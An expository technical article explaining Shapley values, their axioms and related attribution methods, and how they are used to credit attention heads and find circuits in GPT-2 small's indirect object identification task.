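# Shapley values for crediting a model's components and judging circuits

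## Background: model components, circuits and cooperative games

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a joint payoff among the players who produced it. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as part of cooperative game theory, the study of what groups of players can achieve together. Each player receives the average amount they add to the payoff when they join the group, over all the orders in which the players could join. Machine-learning researchers have since used the rule to explain the predictions of trained models. The players are often the model's inputs, such as the words of a sentence. In mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network computes its outputs, the players can also be parts of the network.

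### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small is a language model that the company OpenAI released in 2019. Suppose it receives the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The sensible next word is "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, called this task indirect object identification (IOI): Mary is the indirect object, John is the subject, and the model should give Mary the higher score. They generated test sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, using only names that form a single token. (A token is the unit of text that the model reads and predicts, usually a word or a piece of one.)

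The score is a logit, a real number that the model outputs for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a single logit means little by itself. The difference between two logits is more informative because it equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two tokens' probabilities.

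Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 in favour of the right name across 100,000 sentences. On a prompt with that difference, Mary is about 35 times as probable as John. The right name was more probable than the wrong one in 99.3% of sentences, but its average probability was 49%. Accuracy is lower when the model must give the right name as its answer, rather than just prefer it to the wrong one. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, had GPT-2 small generate its answer and report 92% accuracy, while *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7%. Each group built its own set of sentences, which probably explains part of the spread.

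GPT-2 small is a transformer with twelve layers. Each layer has twelve attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, so the model has 144 heads and 12 MLP layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how these parts fit together. Every token in the prompt has its own vector, the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output back in. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the last token's vector into logits.

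An attention head moves information between tokens. At each position, it computes a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones, takes a weighted sum of information from those positions, and adds the result to the stream at its own position. A head "attends to" a token when it puts much of its weight on it. An MLP layer processes each position separately, passing its vector through a hidden layer of neurons with a non-linear function and adding the result to the stream. The heads within one layer work in parallel and their outputs are added together, so removing one head leaves the others in that layer unchanged but alters the stream that later layers read.

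A component is any part of the network that an experimenter can intervene on separately, such as a head, an MLP layer or a single neuron. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits and found 26 heads, of seven types, that matter for IOI. Heads are numbered below by layer and then by head, both counted from zero.

| Type | Heads | Role on the example prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
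| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal a repetition |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Produce a similar signal by attending to the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the last word and turn the name movers' attention away from John |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the last word, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
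| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names in the same way but lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over from the name movers when those are missing |

Together the heads list the names so far, remove the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains, a procedure that a person could follow by hand. Some heads fit their labels less well than others. Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 have blurred attention patterns, and the eight backup heads are a mixed group, only four of which closely resemble the ordinary name movers.

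### Ablation and patching

The evidence for these roles comes largely from interventions. Ablating a component means running the model with the component's output replaced by something that lacks the information of interest. The simplest replacement is zero. Wang and colleagues found zeros noisy in practice, so they used the component's average output over sentences with the same template but three unrelated names. That average keeps information about the sentence's grammar but not about which name occurred twice.

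Patching takes the replacement from a run on one other prompt. Here, the example above is the clean prompt. In the corrupted prompt, the second "John" becomes "Mary", so the sentence reads "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" and the right answer changes to John. The procedure for one head, say 9.9, is as follows.

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and record the logit difference, Mary minus John.
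2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and save the output of head 9.9 at every token.
3. Run it on the clean prompt again, but overwrite the output of head 9.9 with the saved one. All later layers compute as usual from the altered stream.
4. Record the new logit difference. The change from step 1 is the effect of patching head 9.9.

A sweep repeats steps 2 to 4 for every head. Which components it detects depends on the pair of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a prompt about the country that Angela Merkel leads, patched from one about Joe Biden. The patch detects components that deal with which politician the prompt names, but misses any component that only contributes "the answer is a country", because its output is much the same in both runs. Likewise, with the two IOI prompts above, a head that merely raises the logits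 of all names will show no effect.

Researchers can also run the experiment in reverse, patching clean activations into the corrupted run to see which of them restore the answer "Mary". Heimersheim and Nanda call the first direction noising and the second denoising, and they stress that the two can identify different components. If a later component needs signals from both A and B, noising either one breaks the behaviour, so noising identifies both. Denoising A alone restores nothing, because B is still corrupted. If either signal is enough, denoising identifies both, but noising them one at a time identifies neither, because the remaining signal is enough to preserve the behaviour.

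GPT-2 small contains something close to the second arrangement. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. The heads that write the answer would look almost irrelevant if judged by that number alone.

Patching one head at a time can also miss heads that belong to the circuit. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) restored single heads on 500 IOI prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect lay two standard deviations from the mean. Using the name swap above and measuring the logit difference, they detected one of the three name movers. The sweep was incomplete, but every head it detected was on the list that Wang and colleagues had drawn up. They conclude that recovering the full list takes manual inspection and path patching,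 which lets a patch reach only chosen later components.

### What a circuit claims

A circuit is a subset of components, with or without the connections between them, that researchers propose as the part of the model responsible for a given behaviour. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) describes the usual way to find one. Researchers choose a behaviour and a measure of it, decide how finely to divide the model, and then use patching to remove whatever the behaviour does not need until a small part remains. Dividing the model more finely can make the search much larger. GPT-2 small has 156 heads and MLP layers, but Khadka counts roughly 32,000 connections between them.

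Researchers test a circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. With all heads outside the IOI circuit mean-ablated, Wang and colleagues still measured a logit difference of about 3.10, or 87% of the full model's 3.56. They therefore claim that the circuit is sufficient under a particular ablation, on a particular set of sentences. This doesn't imply that it is the smallest sufficient circuit, and Heimersheim and Nanda note that authors typically don't claim that. The IOI circuit also doesn't cover the whole model, since Wang and colleagues left every MLP layer intact. Removing any single MLP layer other than the first did little harm, but removing all of those after the first destroyed the behaviour, so the circuit's 26 heads depend on MLP layers that the circuit leaves out.

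It is also uncertain how far the findings carry over to larger models. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found that few heads affect the logits directly, but not all of those heads attended to the two names. Researchers still continue to study the small model. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* gives practical reasons: the answer is one token, so it is easy to score, the templates vary in controlled ways, and new results can be checked against existing ones.

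### The network as a cooperative game

A cooperative game consists of a finite set of players $N$ and a function $v$ that assigns a number to every subset of $N$. Each subset $S$ is called a coalition, and $v(S)$ is the payoff its members would obtain without help from the other players. By convention, the empty coalition gets nothing, so $v(\emptyset) = 0$. A game with $n$ players specifies a payoff for each of the $2^n$ possible coalitions, but not how to credit each player. A rule such as the Shapley value uses these payoffs to assign one number to each player.

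Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, describe how to apply cooperative games to models. A player is anything that an explanation could be about, such as a character, token, embedding or neuron. The payoff is some quality of the prediction, such as its correctness or confidence. Because a network can't run with parts missing, the experimenter replaces players outside the coalition with something that cannot affect the outcome, such as a vector of zeros.

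For IOI, the players are the 144 heads, and $v(S)$ is the logit difference when the heads in $S$ compute as usual and all the others are ablated. An ablated head's output is replaced with a reference value, and a different choice of reference value makes a different game. A model with every head ablated still produces some logit difference. If the reference values are patched from the corrupted prompt above, this is the logit difference on the corrupted prompt, which is normally negative because the right answer there is John. Subtracting it from every payoff restores the convention that $v(\emptyset) = 0$.

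Each experiment described so far gives one or two entries in the list. The full set of heads has a payoff of 3.56, before any subtraction. The coalition of all heads except the three name movers has a payoff of about 3.4. The IOI circuit, at 3.10, is also a coalition, but its players are finer than whole heads because Wang and colleagues ablated each head separately at each token position. Noising a single head $i$ gives $v(N \setminus \{i\})$, the payoff of all the other heads. Denoising a single head does not give $v(\{i\})$, because the clean activation put into the corrupted run depends on what every earlier component computed on the clean prompt. A head alone in its coalition has to compute its output from a stream to which all other heads have contributed only reference values.

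Patching one head at a time therefore measures only 144 of the roughly $2 \times 10^{43}$ coalition values. The others matter too. For example, the backup heads' contribution is visible only in coalitions without the name movers.

Researchers have chosen different model components as players. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, used individual neurons and defined the value function over subsets of them. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) likewise defines $v(S)$ as the performance of the network with only the units in $S$. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) treats the three inputs to a single attention head as the players: the query and key, which together set the attention weights, and the value, which supplies the content to be moved. Each input comes from either the clean or the corrupted prompt, so there are eight coalitions, few enough to compute them all.

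Feature attribution is the older and more familiar use of Shapley values, and its players are input features. On the IOI prompt the players would be the words, and a coalition would be the prompt with some of its words masked. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) describes the best-known method of this family, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). It also mentions other researchers' work on an intermediate case, where the player is the model's attention to a given token. Attribution to words can show that the second "John" matters to the answer, but not which heads use it.

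Researchers use a game of this kind for two tasks. The first is to divide credit by giving each of the 144 heads a number for its share in the logit difference. The second is to find a circuit, a small set of heads that keeps most of the logit difference when the rest are ablated. Although the tasks are distinct, researchers often combine them. According to Mueller and colleagues, circuit discovery often means scoring every component by its importance and keeping those above a threshold, so the scores that divide credit also select the circuit. Their benchmark evaluates only the second task, by measuring how much of the full model's logit difference each method's circuits recover at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them.

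## The Shapley value: formula, axioms and a worked example

The Shapley values for an invented game with four heads can be calculated by hand. Heads A and B are redundant, so the logit difference rises by 4 whether one or both are intact. Head C adds 1.5 whichever other heads are intact, and head D adds nothing. A and B are a simplified version of a name mover head and its backup in GPT-2 small.

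The game has 16 coalitions but only four different payoffs.

| Intact heads (with or without D) | Payoff |
|---|---|
| None of A, B and C | 0 |
| C only | 1.5 |
| A, B or both, without C | 4 |
| A, B or both, with C | 5.5 |

### Averaging over joining orders

Imagine starting with every head ablated and restoring them one at a time. A head's marginal contribution is the change in payoff when it joins, and it depends on which heads are already there. In the order A, B, C, D, head A contributes 4 and head B contributes 0. If B joins before A, those two numbers swap. Nothing in the game favours one order over another, so the Shapley value averages over all of them. For a game with $n$ players, the value of player $i$ is

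$$\phi_i(v) = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \left[ v(P_i^\pi \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^\pi) \right]$$

where $\pi$ runs through the $n!$ possible orders and $P_i^\pi$ is the set of players who join before $i$ in the order $\pi$.

Four heads can join in 24 orders. D contributes 0 wherever it joins and doesn't affect the others, so we need to list only the six orders of A, B and C, each of which represents four of the 24.

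| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 | 0 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| A, C, B | 4 | 0 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 4 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 4 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| C, A, B | 4 | 0 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 4 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Average | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 5.5 |

The Shapley values are therefore 2 for A, 2 for B, 1.5 for C and 0 for D. A real model has far too many orders to list, so researchers estimate the average from a sample.

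What a player adds depends on which players came before it, but not on the sequence in which they came. Grouping the orders by the coalition $S$ that precedes player $i$ gives a second form of the same formula:

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right]$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ precede $i$ in a random order. Of the $n!$ possible orders, $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!$ meet this condition, because the members of $S$ can arrive in $|S|!$ sequences and the players after $i$ in $(n-|S|-1)!$. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the value as what a player can expect to add to a randomly formed coalition.

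In a random ordering, player $i$ is equally likely to join at any of the $n$ positions, so the coalitions of each size have a combined weight of $1/n$, which they share equally. Coalitions of different sizes can therefore have different weights. In the four-head game, the empty coalition and the coalition of all three other heads each have a weight of 1/4, and the remaining six coalitions each have a weight of 1/12. Head A adds 4 to the four coalitions that lack B: the empty one, C alone, D alone, and C with D. Their weights sum to 1/4 + 3/12 = 1/2. A adds nothing to the other four, so its value is half of 4, or 2, as before.

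### Joining first and joining last

Two simpler measures of a head's importance each use only one term of this sum. The leave-one-out effect, $v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$, is the head's marginal contribution when it joins last. Researchers measure this effect when they noise one head at a time. The effect of a head alone, $v(\{i\})$, is its marginal contribution when it joins first.

| Measure | A | B | C | D | Sum |
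|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone (joins first) | 4 | 4 | 1.5 | 0 | 9.5 |
| Leave-one-out (joins last) | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Shapley value | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 5.5 |

Only the Shapley values sum to the 5.5 that the four heads produce together. Summing the effects of each head alone counts the contribution of A and B twice, and summing the leave-one-out effects omits it.

When players need each other, the leave-one-out effects are too large instead. In *The Shapley Value*, their slides for a game theory course, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham describe a game in which all the players together produce 1 and any smaller coalition produces nothing. Removing any player reduces the payoff to 0, so every player has a leave-one-out effect of 1. With a hundred players, these effects add up to 100, although the payoff is only 1. Each player's effect alone is 0. The Shapley value gives each of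 the hundred players 0.01.

The three measures also differ in practice. Mohammadi (2024), in *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, asked language models to choose between a five-hour flight for $200 and a two-hour flight for $350. The players were the 49 pieces of the prompt, mostly single words, and the payoff was the log-odds of one answer over the other. Removing a price or a travel time from the complete prompt changed the log-odds by several times that item's Shapley value. Mohammadi's explanation is that the Shapley value also averages over prompts with few other words, where a price means little. Mohammadi therefore reports all three measures for each piece.

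A head's Shapley value can likewise differ from its leave-one-out effect. In a game with the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, the leave-one-out effect has a weight of 1/144 in a head's Shapley value. The rest of the average comes from the head's effect in models where at least one other head is ablated, and usually many are. Someone who prefers the Shapley value to the leave-one-out effect needs a reason to care about the head's effect in those models.

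### Four axioms

The usual reason for using the Shapley value is a theorem that Shapley proved while working on a different problem. *Introduction to the Shapley value* (2009) describes his 1953 paper as a proposal for putting a number on the value of playing a game. Game theory assumed that players could evaluate any prospect they might face, and having to play a game is one such prospect. *The Shapley Value as a von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility* (Roth, 1977) made this interpretation precise. It showed that the Shapley value equals the utility of playing the game exactly when the player is neutral to both ordinary risk, as in a lottery, and strategic risk, which arises from the dealings between players. Attention heads have no attitude to risk, so this interpretation has no obvious counterpart in a network, but the theorem still applies because it concerns only payoffs and numbers.

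Shapley wrote down conditions that a value should meet and proved that only one rule meets them. Endriss (2025) presents these conditions as four axioms in a university lecture, *Fairness in Coalitional Games*.

Efficiency requires the players' values to sum to $v(N)$. For heads, this sum is the intact model's logit difference minus the logit difference when every head is ablated. The Shapley value satisfies the axiom because the marginal contributions in any order add up to $v(N)$, as each row of the table of orders shows. Converting the values into percentages of the total can mislead, because a head that lowers the logit difference can have a negative value, and the remaining heads then account for more than 100%.

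Under the symmetry axiom, two players who add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them receive the same value. A and B meet this condition. The condition depends only on payoffs, so two heads can be symmetric even if they are in different layers and attend to different words.

Under the null player axiom, a player who adds nothing to any coalition receives a value of 0. D is a null player. A has a leave-one-out effect of 0 but is not a null player, because it adds 4 whenever B is absent. Endriss uses a slightly stronger version, the dummy player axiom, under which a player who adds the same amount to every coalition receives exactly that amount. Under this version, C must receive 1.5.

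Additivity requires that if two games with the same players are combined by adding their payoffs for each coalition, each player's value in the combined game is the sum of its values in the two games. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a classifier and two sets of data, where a feature's value on the pooled data equals the sum of its values on the two sets. Multiplying every payoff by a constant also multiplies every Shapley value by that constant, so the same holds for averages. A researcher with 100 IOI prompts can therefore compute a head's value on each prompt and average the results, or average each coalition's logit differences first and compute the value once, and get the same answer. The two procedures would generally disagree if the payoff were the median logit difference, because a median is not a sum over prompts.

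### Why only one rule satisfies the axioms

The proof breaks the game into pieces so simple that the axioms leave no choice about how to divide them. The size of each piece is an interaction dividend, also known as a Harsanyi dividend: the part of a coalition's payoff that none of its smaller subsets accounts for. Writing $d(T)$ for the dividend of a coalition $T$,

$$d(T) = v(T) - \sum_{\emptyset \neq R \subsetneq T} d(R)$$

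One computes the dividends starting with the smallest coalitions. A single head has no smaller non-empty subsets, so its dividend is its payoff when it is the only member: 4 for A, 4 for B, 1.5 for C and 0 for D. The pair AB has a payoff of 4, but the dividends of A and B add up to 8, so the pair's dividend is −4, which corrects for counting the same contribution twice. The pair AC has a payoff of 5.5, which is 4 plus 1.5, so its dividend is 0. The dividends of all the remaining coalitions are also 0.

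Now let $u_T$ be the game in which a coalition has a payoff of 1 if it contains every member of $T$ and 0 otherwise. Every game is a sum of such games, each multiplied by its dividend. For the four heads,

$$v = 4u_A + 4u_B + 1.5u_C - 4u_{AB}$$

The argument, as Endriss presents it, takes a single term $d(T)\,u_T$ and treats it as a game by itself.

1. A player outside $T$ never changes the payoff, so the null player axiom (or the dummy player axiom) gives it 0.
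2. The members of $T$ are interchangeable, because the payoff appears only once all of them are present. Symmetry gives them equal values.
3. The full payoff of this game is $d(T)$, so by efficiency each member of $T$ receives $d(T)/|T|$.
4. The original game is the sum of these terms, so by additivity each player's value is the sum of its shares:

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{d(T)}{|T|}$$

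Head A receives its own 4 plus half of −4, which makes 2. The same calculation gives B 2, while C keeps its 1.5 and D receives 0. Any rule that satisfies the four axioms must produce these numbers. The Shapley value, which is the average over joining orders, satisfies all four, so such a rule exists.

The proof needs games with negative payoffs, such as $-4u_{AB}$. Endriss at first allows only non-negative payoffs and lifts the restriction for the proof, for purely technical reasons. Interpretability researchers have to allow negative payoffs anyway, since the logit difference is negative when a model gives the wrong name a higher logit than the right one.

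The Shapley value and the two simpler measures differ only in how they count joint dividends. The effect of a head alone includes only its own dividend. Its leave-one-out effect is the sum of all dividends in which it takes part, each counted in full. For A, that is 4 minus 4, or 0. The Shapley value gives each member an equal share of a joint dividend. All three measures agree on C and D, which have no joint dividends.

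### Do the axioms express fairness?

People often recommend the Shapley value as the fair way to divide a payoff. "Fair" has a clear meaning in a partnership because the partners have claims on the profit. The components of a network, such as attention heads, have no such claims, so each axiom needs a different justification when applied to them.

Efficiency is reasonable if the task is to divide a total, but it is less relevant to someone who wants to know what happens when head A fails. The effect is 0 if B is intact and 4 if it isn't. The Shapley value of 2 is the average of these, and no experiment that adds or removes A alone will produce an effect of 2. The average can also mislead someone choosing which heads to keep, since A and B both rank above C although only one of them is needed.

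Symmetry can give a backup head as much credit as the head it backs up. Suppose that A writes the answer in the intact model and B takes over only when A is ablated. The payoffs are the same as if both heads were active and either one were enough, so A and B are symmetric and receive 2 each. That is a defensible way to credit what each head could do, but it doesn't show which head the intact model relies on. To find that out, a researcher has to look at the heads' activations as well as the payoffs.

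Endriss finds the case for the first three axioms convincing but expects some people to disagree with additivity. The classic objection comes from bargaining. Suppose players 2 and 3 can earn 1 together in one game, and players 1 and 2 can earn 1 together in another. Splitting each payoff equally and adding the results gives player 2 a total of 1 and the other two players 1/2 each. But if all three negotiate over both games at once, players 1 and 3 can refuse to work with player 2, who then earns nothing. They might use that threat to obtain an equal three-way split. Additivity rules this out because it treats each game separately.

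This objection has little force for networks, because heads don't make threats and the model's run on one prompt doesn't affect its run on the next. Additivity is then a convenient rule for averaging over prompts, though this has little to do with fairness. The proof also applies additivity to terms like $-4u_{AB}$, which don't correspond to any prompt, and assumes that the axioms hold for those terms too.

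Two results make this assumption less worrying. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that it is enough for the axioms to hold for games built by adding and subtracting subgames of $v$. A subgame uses the same payoffs but lets only some of the players contribute, which for a network means keeping certain heads ablated throughout. For example, the term $-4u_{AB}$ equals the subgame of A and B, minus the subgame of A, minus the subgame of B. The proof can therefore use only games that come from the model under study.

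In the other result, Young (1982) replaced both additivity and the null player axiom with strong monotonicity. He presented the result in a working paper, *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value without Linearity*, and published it as an article in 1985. Strong monotonicity requires that if a player's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in one game as in another, its value must be at least as large too. Young proved that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity.

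A researcher could apply this axiom to the same head before and after further training. If the head adds at least as much to every coalition after the training as before, its credit should not fall. This requirement is easier to accept as a principle for assigning credit than a rule about adding games.

Strong monotonicity also implies that a head's value depends only on its own marginal contributions. If a head's marginal contributions are identical in two games, its value in each game must be at least as large as in the other, so the two values are equal. This is enough to determine head A's value in the four-head game without adding the values of different games together.

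1. A's marginal contributions depend only on the terms that involve A, so A has the same value in the smaller game $4u_A - 4u_{AB}$.
2. In that smaller game, B's marginal contributions depend only on the term $-4u_{AB}$. If that term is the whole game, A and B are symmetric and share a payoff of −4, so B receives −2. B must therefore also receive −2 in the smaller game.
3. C and D add nothing in either of these games. Their marginal contributions match those in a game where every payoff is 0, and there symmetry and efficiency give everyone 0. So C and D receive 0.
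4. The full payoff of the smaller game is 4 − 4 = 0. With B at −2 and the others at 0, efficiency leaves 2 for A.

Young's working paper assumes superadditivity, which means that two coalitions with no members in common are worth at least as much together as the sum of their separate values. Redundant heads violate this assumption, since A and B each produce 4 alone but only 4 together. The theorem still applies to models with backup heads, because the steps above don't use the assumption and the same method of discarding terms works for games in general. However, it doesn't resolve the difficulty with idle backups, because Young keeps the symmetry axiom.

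### What the Banzhaf value gives up

It would be simpler to give every coalition the same weight. The result is the Banzhaf value, which Endriss traces to a 1965 paper on voting:

$$\beta_i(v) = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right]$$

In the four-head game, each head's Banzhaf value equals its Shapley value. A's is again 2, for example, because half of the coalitions it can join lack B. The two values differ only when three or more players interact. Each member of a coalition $T$ receives $d(T)/2^{|T|-1}$ of its dividend $d(T)$ under the Banzhaf value and $d(T)/|T|$ under the Shapley value. Both rules divide a pair's dividend by two, but the Banzhaf value divides the dividend of a group of three by four, so the three shares don't add up to the dividend.

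The Banzhaf value therefore satisfies symmetry, additivity and the null player axiom but not efficiency. Endriss gives an example with three players who produce nothing alone. Players 1 and 2 together produce 7, players 1 and 3 produce 6, players 2 and 3 produce 5, and all three produce 10. The Banzhaf values are 4.5, 4 and 3.5, which add up to 12. The Shapley values are about 3.83, 3.33 and 2.83, which add up to 10.

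When heads are redundant, their Banzhaf values sum to less than their joint effect. Suppose eight heads are interchangeable and any one of them is enough to add 4 to the logit difference. A head then contributes only when the other seven are all absent, which is the case in just one of the 128 coalitions those seven can form. Each head's Banzhaf value is therefore about 0.03, and the eight values sum to 0.25, so a reader could easily conclude that the group hardly matters. In a random joining order, each head has a one-in-eight chance of coming first, so each Shapley value is 0.5 and the sum is 4. Rescaling the Banzhaf values can give the right total, but it violates additivity.

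The two rules also weight ablated models differently. With 144 heads, about 95% of the coalitions that a given head can join contain between 60 and 83 of the others, so the Banzhaf value mostly measures what a head adds when around half of the network is missing. The Shapley value gives those sizes a combined weight of only one sixth and spreads the rest over smaller and larger coalitions. Neither rule concentrates on models that are close to intact. If the aim is only to rank heads, it may not matter much that the Banzhaf value doesn't preserve the total, and the choice depends on which ablated models are more informative. The four axioms don't address that question directly, and they support the Shapley value here only because it preserves the total.

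### SHAP and feature attribution

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP at a time when there were many competing methods of feature attribution and little agreement on how to choose between them. They observed that six of these methods explain a prediction in the same form, as a constant plus one number for each feature that is present:

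$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z'_i$$

Here $M$ is the number of features, and $z'_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if missing. Three of the six methods already relied on Shapley values. One retrained the model on every subset of the features, and the other two used sampling to reduce the computation. The remaining three were LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs around one input, and DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass credit backwards through a network.

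Lundberg and Lee then looked for numbers $\phi_i$ with three properties. Local accuracy requires the constant and the features' numbers to sum to the model's output, which is efficiency in another form. Missingness requires a feature that is absent from the input to get 0. Consistency is Young's strong monotonicity. If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, that feature's number must not fall. They concluded from Young's theorem that only the Shapley values have all three properties, and that any method of this form that produces other numbers must violate local accuracy or consistency.

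Their list does not include symmetry. Lundberg and Lee had included it alongside efficiency and monotonicity in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), but they treat it as redundant in the 2017 paper. But the three properties in that paper don't guarantee it. Suppose someone always credits the four heads in the fixed order A, B, C, D, giving them 4, 0, 1.5 and 0. The credits sum to 5.5, an absent head gets nothing, and no head's credit can fall when its marginal contributions rise. Symmetry is needed to rule out this division, so the uniqueness of SHAP values depends on it too.

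In SHAP, the payoff of a set of features is the model's expected output when only those features are known. With no features known, this is the model's average output, the constant $\phi_0$. The SHAP values divide the difference between that average and the actual prediction among the features. Lundberg and Lee report user studies in which SHAP agreed with human intuition better than several existing methods did. Such studies are relevant to how people assign credit, but they can't show which parts of a network produce an answer.

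The uniqueness result applies only once the game is fixed. Lundberg and Lee state their theorem for a given way of representing missing features, and a different representation can change the payoffs and therefore the Shapley values. Similarly, heads A and B might look redundant when they are ablated to zero but not when they are patched with activations from a corrupted prompt. Each method defines its own game with its own unique Shapley values, and the axioms don't determine which method to use.

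## Defining the game: players and what their absence means

Computing Shapley values requires first choosing which parts of the model are the players and what the model uses in place of an absent player. Either choice can change a head's credit, even if the model and the prompt stay the same.

### Splitting and merging players

A network can be divided into players in many ways. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) lists single neurons, directions in activation space, token embeddings, attention heads and whole layers as parts that could be ablated. Connections between components, or edges, can also be players. To ablate the edge from a head to one later component, an experimenter gives the replacement value only to that component, while all others still receive the head's real output. Ablating a head amounts to ablating every edge that leaves it, so the game over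 heads is the game over edges with each head's outgoing edges merged into one player.

Merging players can change their combined credit and the credit other players receive. In the four-head game, heads A and B are redundant and receive 2 each. If a researcher splits A into two halves and A's contribution needs both, B adds 4 unless both halves join before it. That happens in a third of the joining orders, so B's value rises to 2.67. If either half is enough, the two halves and B are interchangeable and receive 1.33 each.

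| Players | A in total | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A as one player | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| A split, both halves needed | 1.33 | 2.67 | 1.5 |
| A split, either half enough | 2.67 | 1.33 | 1.5 |

C's value stays the same because C shares no interaction dividend with the others. B's value changes because splitting A changes how many players share the joint dividend. The same would happen with backup heads. Suppose a name mover has eight backups and any one of the nine heads is enough. With nine players, the name mover receives a ninth of their joint effect. If a researcher treats the backups as one player, the name mover receives half.

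Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) describe the same problem for input features in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. They add an exact duplicate of one feature to a two-feature model. The other feature used to join after the single copy in half of the orders. It now joins after at least one of the two copies in two thirds of them, so its credit can change even though the model behaves as before on real data. If one copy is a sensitive attribute and the other a harmless-looking proxy, two fairness audits that list different features will report different numbers.

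Dividing credit in stages also changes the result. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives the example of a product of three features that are all 1 in the input and 0 when absent. Each feature receives 1/3 if the three are players in one game. Deep SHAP, a version of SHAP, instead divides credit layer by layer. If the network first multiplies features 1 and 2 and then multiplies the result by feature 3, Deep SHAP gives feature 3 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each. If the network multiplies features 2 and 3 first, feature 1 receives the 1/2.

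Sundararajan and Najmi also split each feature's change from its reference value into many small steps and make every step a player. As the steps shrink, the features' totals approach those of Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradient along the straight line from the reference input to the actual one. For the function $(x_1 + x_2)^3$, going from (0, 0) to (5, 1), the two-player Shapley values are 170 and 46, while Integrated Gradients gives 180 and 36. Both pairs add up to 216. A feature's score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the other players are.

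### Query, key and value as players

The game in *Circuit Fingerprints* has only three players, the query, key and value inputs of one attention head. To obtain its payoff on an IOI prompt, a researcher runs the two names through the model separately and subtracts their vectors at the last layer. The difference is a direction that separates one answer from the other. The payoff $S_C$ measures how far the head's output moves in that direction when the inputs in coalition $C$ come from the clean prompt and the rest from the corrupted one. With eight coalitions, the Shapley value of the query has a short closed form:

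$$\phi_Q = \tfrac{1}{3}[S_Q - S_\emptyset] + \tfrac{1}{6}[S_{QK} - S_K] + \tfrac{1}{6}[S_{QV} - S_V] + \tfrac{1}{3}[S_{QKV} - S_{KV}]$$

The fractions are the general formula's weights for three players. The key and the value have formulas of the same form, and the three Shapley values sum to $S_{QKV} - S_\emptyset$. In GPT-2 small, most of the name movers' credit went to the query. This fits the account by Wang and colleagues, in which the S-inhibition heads control where the name movers attend. The S-inhibition heads' credit went mostly to the key.

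*Circuit Fingerprints* then uses these values to score edges. Each earlier component supplies some share of the signal that reaches a head's query, key and value. The method weights the three shares by the Shapley values and multiplies the result by the head's own importance. The resulting circuits are reasonable but not the best available. For IOI in GPT-2 small, they scored 0.06 on a distance measure where 0 means that circuits of all sizes match the full model. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each edge, scored 0.03, as did its variant EAP-IG, which averages gradients along a path. Across eleven combinations of model and task, the *Circuit Fingerprints* circuits always did worse than EAP-IG's and matched or beat EAP's in four.

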